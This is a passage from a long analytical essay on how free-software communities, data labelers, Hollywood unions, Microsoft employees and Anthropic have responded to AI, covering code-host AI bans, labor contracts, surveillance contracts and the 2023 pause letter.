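Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, objected in *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026) two days after the vote closed. He wants GitHub to have a real competitor, preferably an association. But he also wants a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a company. He couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects an AI had written, so he couldn't tell whether they counted as "mostly" AI-written. He would have preferred either a total ban or rules against spam and heavy resource use. He also disputed the premise, arguing that developers can use LLMs to take power away from large corporations.

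His complaint about vagueness is sound, and Codeberg's informal guidelines only partly address it. It is harder to demand neutrality from Codeberg, because it has only ever hosted free software and so was never neutral.

Codeberg has lost at least one project because of the ban. Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*, reported in August that the developers of Helium, a web browser, had removed their mirrors from the site. The loss was small because a mirror is a copy of code hosted elsewhere.

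SourceHut, a code-hosting business, went further. Its founder, sircmpwn, wrote the 2022 essay on open source laundering. On August 27, SourceHut (2026) announced that from September 10 it would prohibit original content "written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs and other generative AI. This covers code, bug reports and emails, as well as programs with AI features. SourceHut's users mostly supported restrictions, but its staff made the decision. The Linux kernel could no longer have its main repository there, although a kernel developer may still keep a personal copy. SourceHut is more lenient than Zig in letting people privately ask an LLM to review their work or look for security holes, as long as they write the code themselves. It relies on users to be honest and won't look for hidden AI use, but it will suspend people it catches lying.

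SourceHut's staff said their reasons were mainly political and ethical. They granted that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them. But they objected to low-paid data work, deportations, surveillance of poor neighborhoods, chatbot users being driven to psychosis or suicide and, above all, harm to the climate. They expect planned AI infrastructure to use about as much electricity as India. The Conservancy had written that individual developers were unlikely to change the companies' behavior. SourceHut replied, in effect, that some individuals run institutions, and that the people in charge of a code host can do more than change their personal habits.

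SourceHut is too small for its ban to reduce electricity use noticeably, but a host can change what its users regard as normal. Wirzenius's comparison with smoking is useful because smoke-free rooms probably did more than private resolutions to make smoking look odd, and they needed owners willing to set the rule. This is the most persuasive case for refusal. It holds even if LLMs are useful and some hidden users are never caught, and it explains why leaving the choice to each contributor isn't neutral when employers and advertisers are pushing them to use LLMs.

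Harm reduction seems most persuasive in the case of employees whose managers have ordered them to use an LLM. One critic of the Conservancy wanted projects to reject patches from these employees, even if that meant refusing contributions from Mozilla, Red Hat and Canonical until they changed their policies. A small project can manage without these patches. The Linux kernel, where employees write most of the changes, could lose many of its developers, while the companies would keep their own versions and their LLMs. The employees, who may dislike the order as much as the critic does, would also lose their place in the community.

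### Free subscriptions for maintainers

Maintainers of important projects also have to decide whether to accept free products from AI companies. In 2026, developers of GCC and glibc, the GNU Project's compiler and C library, received an offer of six months' free LLM use. Corbet expected an "inevitable rugpull" after which the tools would cost money, and hoped that developers would still remember how to write and review code. People replying to him compared the offer to a drug dealer's free first dose. One person pointed out that Anthropic's terms for such subscriptions let it use the recipients in its marketing, while the terms of OpenAI's similar program don't.

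Another called the offer an attempt to "open-wash" the technology. This is a loose use of the word, since nobody was passing off a closed model as open. The charge is that the company gains a good reputation by association, because free software developers elsewhere may stop objecting to its model if the people who maintain GNU's compiler use it.

Kernel developers have lived through a rugpull. From 2002, many of them managed their code with BitKeeper, a proprietary program they could use for free. Its owner ended free use in 2005, and Linus Torvalds wrote a usable version of Git within weeks to replace it. Nobody could replace a leading language model that fast. Open-weight models reduce the problem because developers can keep running copies they already have. In one of the Conservancy's threads, a commenter claimed that such models were already good enough on an ordinary gaming computer.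 Another asked who would train the next ones, and with what data.

A reply to Corbet praised Mark Wielaard, who maintains the server that hosts both projects, for speaking up against the offer. The Software Freedom Conservancy honored Wielaard in August 2026 for decades of work on free software, according to its *Mark J. Wielaard receives 2ⁿᵈ Annual Distinguished Service Award in Software Freedom*.

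### Lists of projects that use AI

Some opponents of AI publish lists of software linked to AI so that users can avoid it. The best known, OpenSlopware, began on Codeberg and named projects that contained generated code, had LLM features, or merely showed signs that someone had used a coding assistant. *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS* reports that its creator took it down after heavy harassment from AI enthusiasts, and that other people republished it. One copy, *open slopware*, includes AI-free alternatives and a request that readers not use the list to harass developers.

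Users who want to avoid AI need this information, and few programs are labeled, but the lists can penalize projects for being open about AI use. In March 2026 the Lemmy user TMP_NKcYUEoM7kXg4qYe asked people to stop linking to the list and gave the password manager KeePassXC as an example. Its maintainers review every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and encourage contributors to disclose AI use. The list cites the blog post explaining this policy as evidence against them. A project that kept quiet might have escaped notice. The lists therefore give maintainers a reason to ignore the Conservancy's call for disclosure, which supports Wirzenius's doubt that anyone would volunteer the information.

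In one of the Conservancy's threads, dalias defended public lists of "slop coders" as legitimate. The user Li, who was undecided, pointed out that someone on such a list who gave up AI, as its compilers presumably want, would find it hard to be accepted back.

### Catastrophic risk goes unmentioned

Neither the Conservancy's recommendations nor Codeberg's explanation of its vote mentions that AI might escape human control. The omission is little evidence of the Conservancy's views, because it deliberately kept to software freedom. It is somewhat better evidence that Codeberg didn't think the risk pressing, because Codeberg's explanation went well beyond code hosting to discuss drinking water, data center noise and Frankfurt's electricity supply. SourceHut's staff wrote about even broader harms, including death and suffering for millions, which they attributed to climate change.

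None of the three rejects the risk either. The closest thing to a rejection is a fediverse remark by the user rotnroll666, who listed the exploitation of data, workers and energy and added that only longtermism could justify it all. Longtermism is the view that the effects on people in the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now, and many of its supporters worry that AI could cause human extinction. rotnroll666 treats that worry as an excuse for present harm, without examining whether AI could cause extinction.

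## Data workers, writers and programmers: AI as a labor dispute

postmarketOS and SourceHut both gave badly paid data work as a reason to refuse AI. The data workers themselves mostly want to keep the work, with better pay and less damage to their health. Hollywood's writers and actors have bargained over AI in a similar spirit, while programmers, few of whom have a union, have had little say. For all three groups the question is who controls the technology at work and who gains from it.

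### Filtering text for ChatGPT

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on text from the web and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second model to detect such text before users saw it, and needed labeled examples to train it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, tens of thousands of passages to label, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

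Sama's workers who labeled text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Three of the four workers interviewed said they had to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling.

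OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which had to cover offices and supervisors as well as wages. Peter Mawhorter of Wellesley College argues that AI companies could get such filtering done on fair terms, but that this would be much more expensive. He makes the same point in *Large Language Models and Labor* (2025) about the writers and artists whose work the models learn from. He seems too pessimistic about the cost of the filtering, at least. Doubling everyone's take-home pay would have added roughly $2 an hour at most, or about 16%, to a contract worth $200,000. Paying everyone who wrote the training data would cost much more.

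Mawhorter also observes that users are spared this material because a few people are exposed to it instead. The harm therefore comes partly from making chatbots safe, and the people who did the work would not have wanted it simply to stop. Sama cancelled its OpenAI projects in early 2022, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, some of them illegal. Most of the labelers moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others were out of work. One told Perrigo that they had protested to managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

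### Organizing when the client can leave

Workers at Sama helped form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. A second group, the Data Labelers Association, signed up 339 people in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 members by June 2026. It wants higher pay, mental health care, benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. AFP (2025) reported that Kenya has no law on data annotation, so the association drew up a code of conduct it hoped the labeling platforms would adopt.

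The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot, using personas assigned by software. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. At one of the association's events, a speaker called Angela compared today's technology companies to the British company that once ruled Kenya. She named Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini as the opponents. She did not name the outsourcing firms that employ most labelers, which is reasonable if the clients set the price.

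Conditions are still poor, though the data are limited. For *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator and the association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers. Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs (94% of the women and 72% of the men). But self-employed labelers pay for their own internet, power and insurance, and after those costs, only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to live on. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. The respondents were volunteers and answered during mass layoffs, so they may well have been unusually worried.

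In April 2026 Sama announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In June a Kenyan court held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The country's union federation called the decision a landmark, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. In August thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. By November Sama was liquidating.

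*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama blamed the lawsuits for its liquidation. Sama had also just lost its Meta contract, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the closure. The new right to bargain is worth much less to workers once their employer has closed and the client has taken its business elsewhere. Kenyan labelers can win against an outsourcing firm without gaining any influence over the company that decides how much labeling to buy, and where.

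### What the writers and actors won in 2023

Hollywood's unions have a stronger position because the studios still need their members and bargain with them collectively. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

A screenwriter earns less for rewriting a script than for writing one. A studio could therefore have a chatbot turn out a bad first draft and pay a writer the lower fee to fix it. The writers' contract deals with this in several clauses, which WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists:

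- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material".
- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script, the writer gets the pay and credit of the first writer.
- A writer may use AI with the company's consent, but the company can't require it.
- The company must tell the writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text.
- The Guild reserves the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

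Most of this works through pay and credit. A studio can still generate a draft with AI, but it can no longer save money by calling the writer's work on that draft a rewrite.

The actors' main worry was the digital replica, a computer-made version of a real performer. Under their 2023 contract, a producer needs the actor's consent to make one and must pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Shaan Sharma, a member of SAG-AFTRA's board, voted against the deal because a producer could hire someone more agreeable instead. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he told the Los Angeles Times (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023). In *A.I. Consent* (2024), the union acknowledged to members that producers could refuse to hire them for declining a scan, but said that producers had always been able to and that actors would now at least know beforehand.

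Sharma's argument is stronger for an unknown actor who needs the job. The rules on pay protect that actor more reliably, because nobody can talk the actor out of them at an audition.

### What changed in 2026

Both unions reached new four-year agreements in 2026 without a strike. The actors' terms below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

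| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Minimum of a day's pay, plus residuals |
| Using replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
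| Wholly synthetic performers | Producer must notify the union and bargain | Producer must also show "significant additional value" |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train commercial AI | No duty to notify the union | Producer must notify the union and, on request, discuss the license and any pay |

Synthetic performers, which resemble no particular actor, caused the most argument. The union had known of no widespread plan to use them in 2024. In 2025, an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood got a great deal of press. People expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay the union what a human would have earned. The studios rejected the idea because they regarded the situation as hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

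The compromise leaves "significant additional value" undefined. A producer has to show that a synthetic adds something that neither an actor nor an actor's replica could, and if the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award damages of more than the lost wage. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will itself deter producers. That may be true while synthetics are a novelty, but if they become cheap enough, producers could simply accept a month's delay and occasional damages.

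Members approved the deal with 91.42% of the vote, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* gives turnout as 19.25%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes. The two contracts run until mid-2030, which is a long time for clauses about AI to stay unchanged.

The unions won discussions about AI training, but neither contract lets a writer or actor refuse to have their work used for it or guarantees any payment. In October 2026 the Guild's western branch turned to the courts, joining briefs that supported the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. This puts it at odds with EFF's defense of fair use. Writers want control over the use of their work and payment for it, while copyleft supporters ask for free models.

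### Automation, surveillance and the reverse centaur

Brian Merchant writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, named after his book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He told Understanding AI, in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that many people in the labor movement see AI as "the latest iteration in automation or surveillance technology". Employers use it to replace people where they can, monitor the rest, and give management more power over both. The Luddites had a similar complaint. Their employers used machines and cheap, untrained labor to make cloth that was worse but still took away skilled workers' livelihoods.

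Companies can use data from workplace surveillance to automate work. Meta collected data on its employees to train AI, then paused the collection in June 2026 after they objected, IBTimes UK reported in *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Engineers whose daily work becomes training data share some of the problems of data labelers, though they earn far more.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic who has long worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls people who do this kind of work "reverse centaurs." A centaur is a person whom a machine helps, like a chess player using a computer, whereas a reverse centaur helps the machine and works at its pace. His 2025 lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* gives the example of a hospital that buys software to read X-rays. The hospital could have its radiologists read every scan as before and look again whenever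 the software's result differs from theirs, which costs more and finds more tumors. Or it could dismiss most of the radiologists and have the rest approve the software's diagnoses at high speed. When the software misses a tumor, the radiologist who signed off takes the blame.

Doctorow says the software is identical in both hospitals, but the hospitals differ in who decided how to use it and what they wanted to save. Asia's second job, in which software chose his personas, was close to a literal case. Open source maintainers who check generated patches share part of the experience, although they have no boss and can close the patch.

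### What happened to programmers' jobs

American programmers rarely have a contract that could slow their employer down. Managers at Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI. They cancelled a second wave of layoffs when the AI agents underdelivered, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Twenty-six employees have sued over layoffs that they call discriminatory and driven by AI, and Meta denies the allegations (Channels Television, *Meta Employees Allege Discriminatory AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

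A company's own explanation of its layoffs is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. Investors would rather hear that AI has made a firm efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021, while a firm facing a lawsuit has reason to play down AI's role. Payroll records are better evidence, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses those of ADP, a company that pays millions of American workers. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers held steady. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs, even after the researchers accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm.

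That adjustment rules out explanations such as a fall in the firm's sales, but not a cause that hits junior programmers in particular. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and for several years American tax law made companies spread the cost of developing software over five years instead of deducting it at once. A company that reacted by hiring no junior engineers would look just like one that had replaced them with a chatbot. The decline also began when the models were still rather bad at programming, which weakens the AI explanation.

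The Yale Budget Lab, however, reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had shown no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they did see tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers. These results are compatible with the Stanford ones, because a graduate who never gets a first programming job isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

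Something has happened to junior programmers, and AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has measured how much it has contributed. All three studies also predate the coding agents of late 2026, which are the most likely to matter.

### If AI works badly, why does it cost jobs?

Critics in these communities often say both that AI doesn't work and that it is taking people's jobs. Doctorow reconciles the two claims by arguing that workers can lose their jobs to software that can't do them, because a salesman only has to convince the boss that it can.

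A stronger version of the argument doesn't require the employer to be fooled. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, and a system that replaces her costs $10,000 but makes extra mistakes that cost $70,000. If customers and remaining colleagues bear $40,000 of that, the employer pays the other $30,000 plus $10,000 for the system. The employer saves $20,000, but everyone together is $20,000 worse off. Replacing her with an inferior system is then rational for the employer, and such replacements should be most common where someone else bears the cost of the errors.

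Meta's experience partly fits the simpler story, because managers planned around agents that turned out not to be good enough. But they noticed within months and changed course, which suggests that a company can't keep replacing people with bad software for long if it suffers the results itself.

For programming, though, the premise that AI does inferior work has become less and less true. Claude rewrote chardet almost entirely, and nearly everything that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl needed fixing. A programmer who loses work to systems like these has not necessarily lost it to something inferior. Critics who argue from AI's incompetence will have a weaker case with every release. They don't need that premise, because a union would object to management keeping all the gains even from a machine that worked perfectly.

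The reverse centaur argument holds up better than the claim that AI is incompetent. Even that scanner suggested one patch that would have made curl less safe. Someone has to catch that patch, and it is harder to stay alert when nearly everything else is sound.

Conor Lynch argues in In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, published in December 2026, that people could lose their jobs whether the AI industry succeeds or fails. Anthropic told investors about a potential market of some $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. Lynch concludes that the industry has to replace workers on an enormous scale to justify what it has spent. If it fails, which he thinks far more likely, the crash could cause a recession and put people out of work. This part of his argument works even if AI is useless. His claim about replacing workers,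 however, treats a sales pitch as a plan. A potential market is the most a company could conceivably sell to, and some of the revenue could come from work that nobody does today. Still, the figure is fair evidence of what Anthropic's investors hope for.

### Why unions have no single demand

Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because a union bargains with particular employers for particular members. The Writers Guild can make Disney disclose when a chatbot wrote a draft because Disney needs writers, but it has no such leverage over OpenAI. The clause it won also concerns rewrite fees, which don't help nurses or truck drivers.

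Members' interests also conflict. Construction unions get work from data centers that other activists want to stop, and many screenwriters would resent losing a tool their contract allows them to use. When the Guild does turn to legislators, it asks for fairly narrow measures, such as a 2024 bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Union campaigners in Boston have worked to slow the rollout of driverless cars.

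One advantage of a contract over a law is that the union can take a violation to arbitration without waiting for a regulator to act. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and American collective bargaining doesn't cover the data workers in Nairobi.

Contracts have no obvious place for catastrophic risk, so we can infer little from its absence. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. But when Senator Bernie Sanders began to describe AI as a threat to human survival, Merchant found that this was "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think the companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. If AI is improving more slowly than the companies claim, bargaining every four years may be quick enough. People who fear for human survival expect far more to change before 2030 than the next contract could fix.

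## Microsoft workers against surveillance and military contracts

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees who object to what their work helps the Israeli military do to other people, whereas unions mostly bargain over how AI affects their own members. The military uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure customers rent storage, computing power and AI services such as translation in Microsoft's data centers instead of running everything on their own machines.

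### From a petition to a sit-in

No Azure for Apartheid's petition, *Microsoft*, makes four main demands of the company: that it end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose its ties to them and allow an independent audit, call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and protect employees who speak up for Palestinians.

In October 2024 two of the organizers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, held a lunchtime vigil at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired both by phone that evening. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) describes the vigil as unauthorized, though the campaign says it followed the rules for employee fundraisers. Fortune (2025) reported that two more employees lost their jobs after interrupting the company's 50th anniversary event in April 2025.

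The organizers sent executives a petition with thousands of employee signatures in May. That same afternoon Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The finding was incomplete because Microsoft said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

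### Phone calls stored in the Netherlands

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Using Microsoft's Azure cloud, the unit began keeping the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, aiming to store "a million calls an hour".

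The documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear from the documents how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings a few weeks later.

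On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and the protests then escalated. Police arrested 20 people at an encampment on the Redmond campus on August 20. Other protesters paddled kayaks to executives' waterfront homes. On August 26 seven people occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blocking the door with furniture, until police removed them. Smith pointed out to GeekWire that only two of the seven were current employees, and said the protests were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention". Microsoft fired four employees that week.

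Anna Hattle, one of the four, said executives had never answered the May petition. By October the organizers counted more than 2,100 signatures, under 1% of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees. Smith could fairly say the campaign didn't speak for most of the workforce. But the company had been firing the organizers, so the count probably leaves out some employees who agreed with them.

### What Microsoft switched off

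On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. He said the review followed two principles: Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it doesn't read its customers' files. The investigators therefore used Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. They found support for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including its account of cloud storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain under its privacy commitments.

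The fired workers credit their own protests. One of them, Nisreen Jaradat, said in Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) that Microsoft acted within a month of the August escalation. The Guardian's reporting was more likely the immediate cause, since Microsoft ordered the review before the encampment began. But employees had been pressing the company for well over a year, and the Guardian relied partly on Microsoft insiders and internal documents. The campaign probably made it harder for executives to wait for the story to pass.

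The concession was small in practice. The campaign said more than 600 Israeli military subscriptions remained. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved much of its data, apparently to Amazon's cloud, and an Israeli security official quoted by Manila Bulletin (2025) expected "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The decision may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit records. Hattle valued the suspension as a precedent, because no American technology company had previously suspended any service to the Israeli military during the war.

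Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 that would have made the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National (2026). In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left. EFF, which had sided with Microsoft over Copilot, had just joined Amnesty International and others in asking the company to publish its findings. EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that managers could lose their jobs for breaking human rights commitments, but complained that the public had to guess whether this was the reason.

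Microsoft closed the matter in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and states that the company still sells software, cloud storage and AI, including translation, to the defense ministry. It doesn't name the services Microsoft disabled. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and pointed to a new channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This could matter because an engineer with an Israeli clearance may not be free to tell Microsoft what a project is for. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported in August that the organizers still want Microsoft to cut ties completely.

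### Why accuracy can make surveillance worse

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to listen to the archive's 200 million hours of audio. Until recently, a shortage of listeners protected most people whose calls were recorded. Software that transcribes, translates and searches speech removes that protection. Unit 8200 has also used intercepted conversations to build a tool similar to ChatGPT, according to a Guardian report summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025).

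Stenberg's complaint about invented bug reports faded once the models could find real bugs. Better models don't resolve the objection to surveillance, because it concerns who operates the system and against whom. A mistranslated joke could get someone arrested or killed, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also let the unit follow many more people much more closely. More accurate transcripts would also make the archive more useful for justifying arrests. One intelligence officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse, and that by now almost nobody in the occupied territories was "clean".

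Defenders of the system can argue the reverse, that if it prevents attacks, a more accurate version prevents more of them and harms fewer bystanders. Both sides can agree on how well the software works and still disagree about whether an army should hold this much information about people who have no vote over what that army does. Benchmarks can't settle that disagreement, and testing the model for hallucinations wouldn't address the complaint, which is why the campaign asks Microsoft to drop the customer rather than fix the product.

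The complaint is about harm the system does by working as its operators intend, not about AI escaping human control. The petition doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which has little bearing on a campaign about one customer.

### Free software and military users

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200, the campaign's one concession, because the services ran on Microsoft's machines, and its terms of service gave it grounds to do so by forbidding mass surveillance. FOSS developers who sympathize with the campaign lack this kind of control over their own users, which the free software movement set out to abolish. An army that downloads a free program can keep it forever, and the license can't forbid spying or killing because freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

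Some developers want back some control over how others use their code. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a company whose software manages servers, was selling to the American immigration enforcement agency, and he deleted code of his that Chef's customers relied on. Chef restored a copy, as the license allowed. That month Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which lets people use a program only if they respect human rights. Later versions let programmers add specific bans, such as on military use or mass surveillance. Supporters call such licenses "ethical source". They argue that if programmers can require users to give credit or share their changes, they should also be able to forbid them from using the code to hurt people.

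The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation both reject these licenses, and Stallman set out the main objections years before Ehmke wrote her license. A state that wants to torture people will ignore a clause against it, just as it would ignore a "Responsible AI" license. If every author banned a different set of uses, an operating system built from thousands of programs would carry more restrictions than anyone could track. Vague clauses cause trouble even when the user means no harm. Douglas Crockford released some of his code on the condition that it be used "for Good, not Evil", and has said that IBM's lawyers then asked him for permission to use it for evil.

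Stallman's argument about the state is weaker when applied to companies that supply an army or a spy agency, because corporate lawyers read licenses and many firms avoid GPL code out of fear of its terms. An ethical license might therefore deter a contractor, but only if the program were hard to replace.

Free software supporters would do better to reply that freedom 0 limits what a license may forbid, but doesn't oblige anyone to sell to an army, host its data or fix its bugs. No Azure for Apartheid is asking Microsoft to end contracts, so a Debian developer can sign its petition without giving up any principle. Similarly, in the Chef case, the license didn't stop the company, but public criticism led it to announce within days that it would let the government contract lapse. This kind of pressure doesn't, however, help a programmer whose library an army has quietly downloaded.

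### Anthropic's two red lines

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon since 2025, as had OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and set a deadline of 5:01 pm on February 27, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

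According to DW, Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and he opposed fully autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough. The first objection is to the use itself, while better models could remove the second.

A few hours before Amodei announced his refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the military had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. If so, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the limits. But a limit to lawful uses is a weak guarantee, because American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors.

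Employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder counted about 225 signers early on, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10. Some employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared the red lines, but it made its own deal with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal.

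According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI had proposed enforcing such limits by keeping its models in the cloud, where they can't run inside a weapon, and having researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them. Those researchers might see the kind of misuse that Microsoft, which doesn't look at customers' files, learned about from a newspaper. Axios expected the Pentagon to object that the proposal gave a private company too much influence over government work.

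Critics of corporate power can't easily dismiss that objection, since they don't usually want technology executives to decide what a government may do. Amodei answered that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. His answer is persuasive up to a point, because refusing to sell something is different from governing, and the Pentagon had done much more than switch suppliers.

The dispute is a good example of what Benford and Snow call frame bridging. A worker who wants a say in what her employer builds, a civil libertarian who fears surveillance and a safety researcher who wants people to control lethal machines could all sign the same letter because it asked for so little. Anthropic said it had never objected to particular military operations, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, and its limit on surveillance protected only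 people in the United States. An American agency could use Claude to search the phone calls of an entire foreign population without crossing either of Anthropic's lines. No Azure for Apartheid, by contrast, campaigns on behalf of people abroad and wants Microsoft to stop serving an army altogether.

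## The 2023 pause letter and the rejection of extinction risk

Three years before tech workers united behind Anthropic's red lines, a far more ambitious letter divided critics of AI. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), collected 31,810 signatures, but the researchers whose paper it cited first wrote a hostile reply. Anti-corporate critics still use that reply's arguments to reject warnings of human extinction.

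### Two letters in nine days

The pause letter asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It attributed these risks to a race between labs to build systems they could not understand or reliably control. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause.

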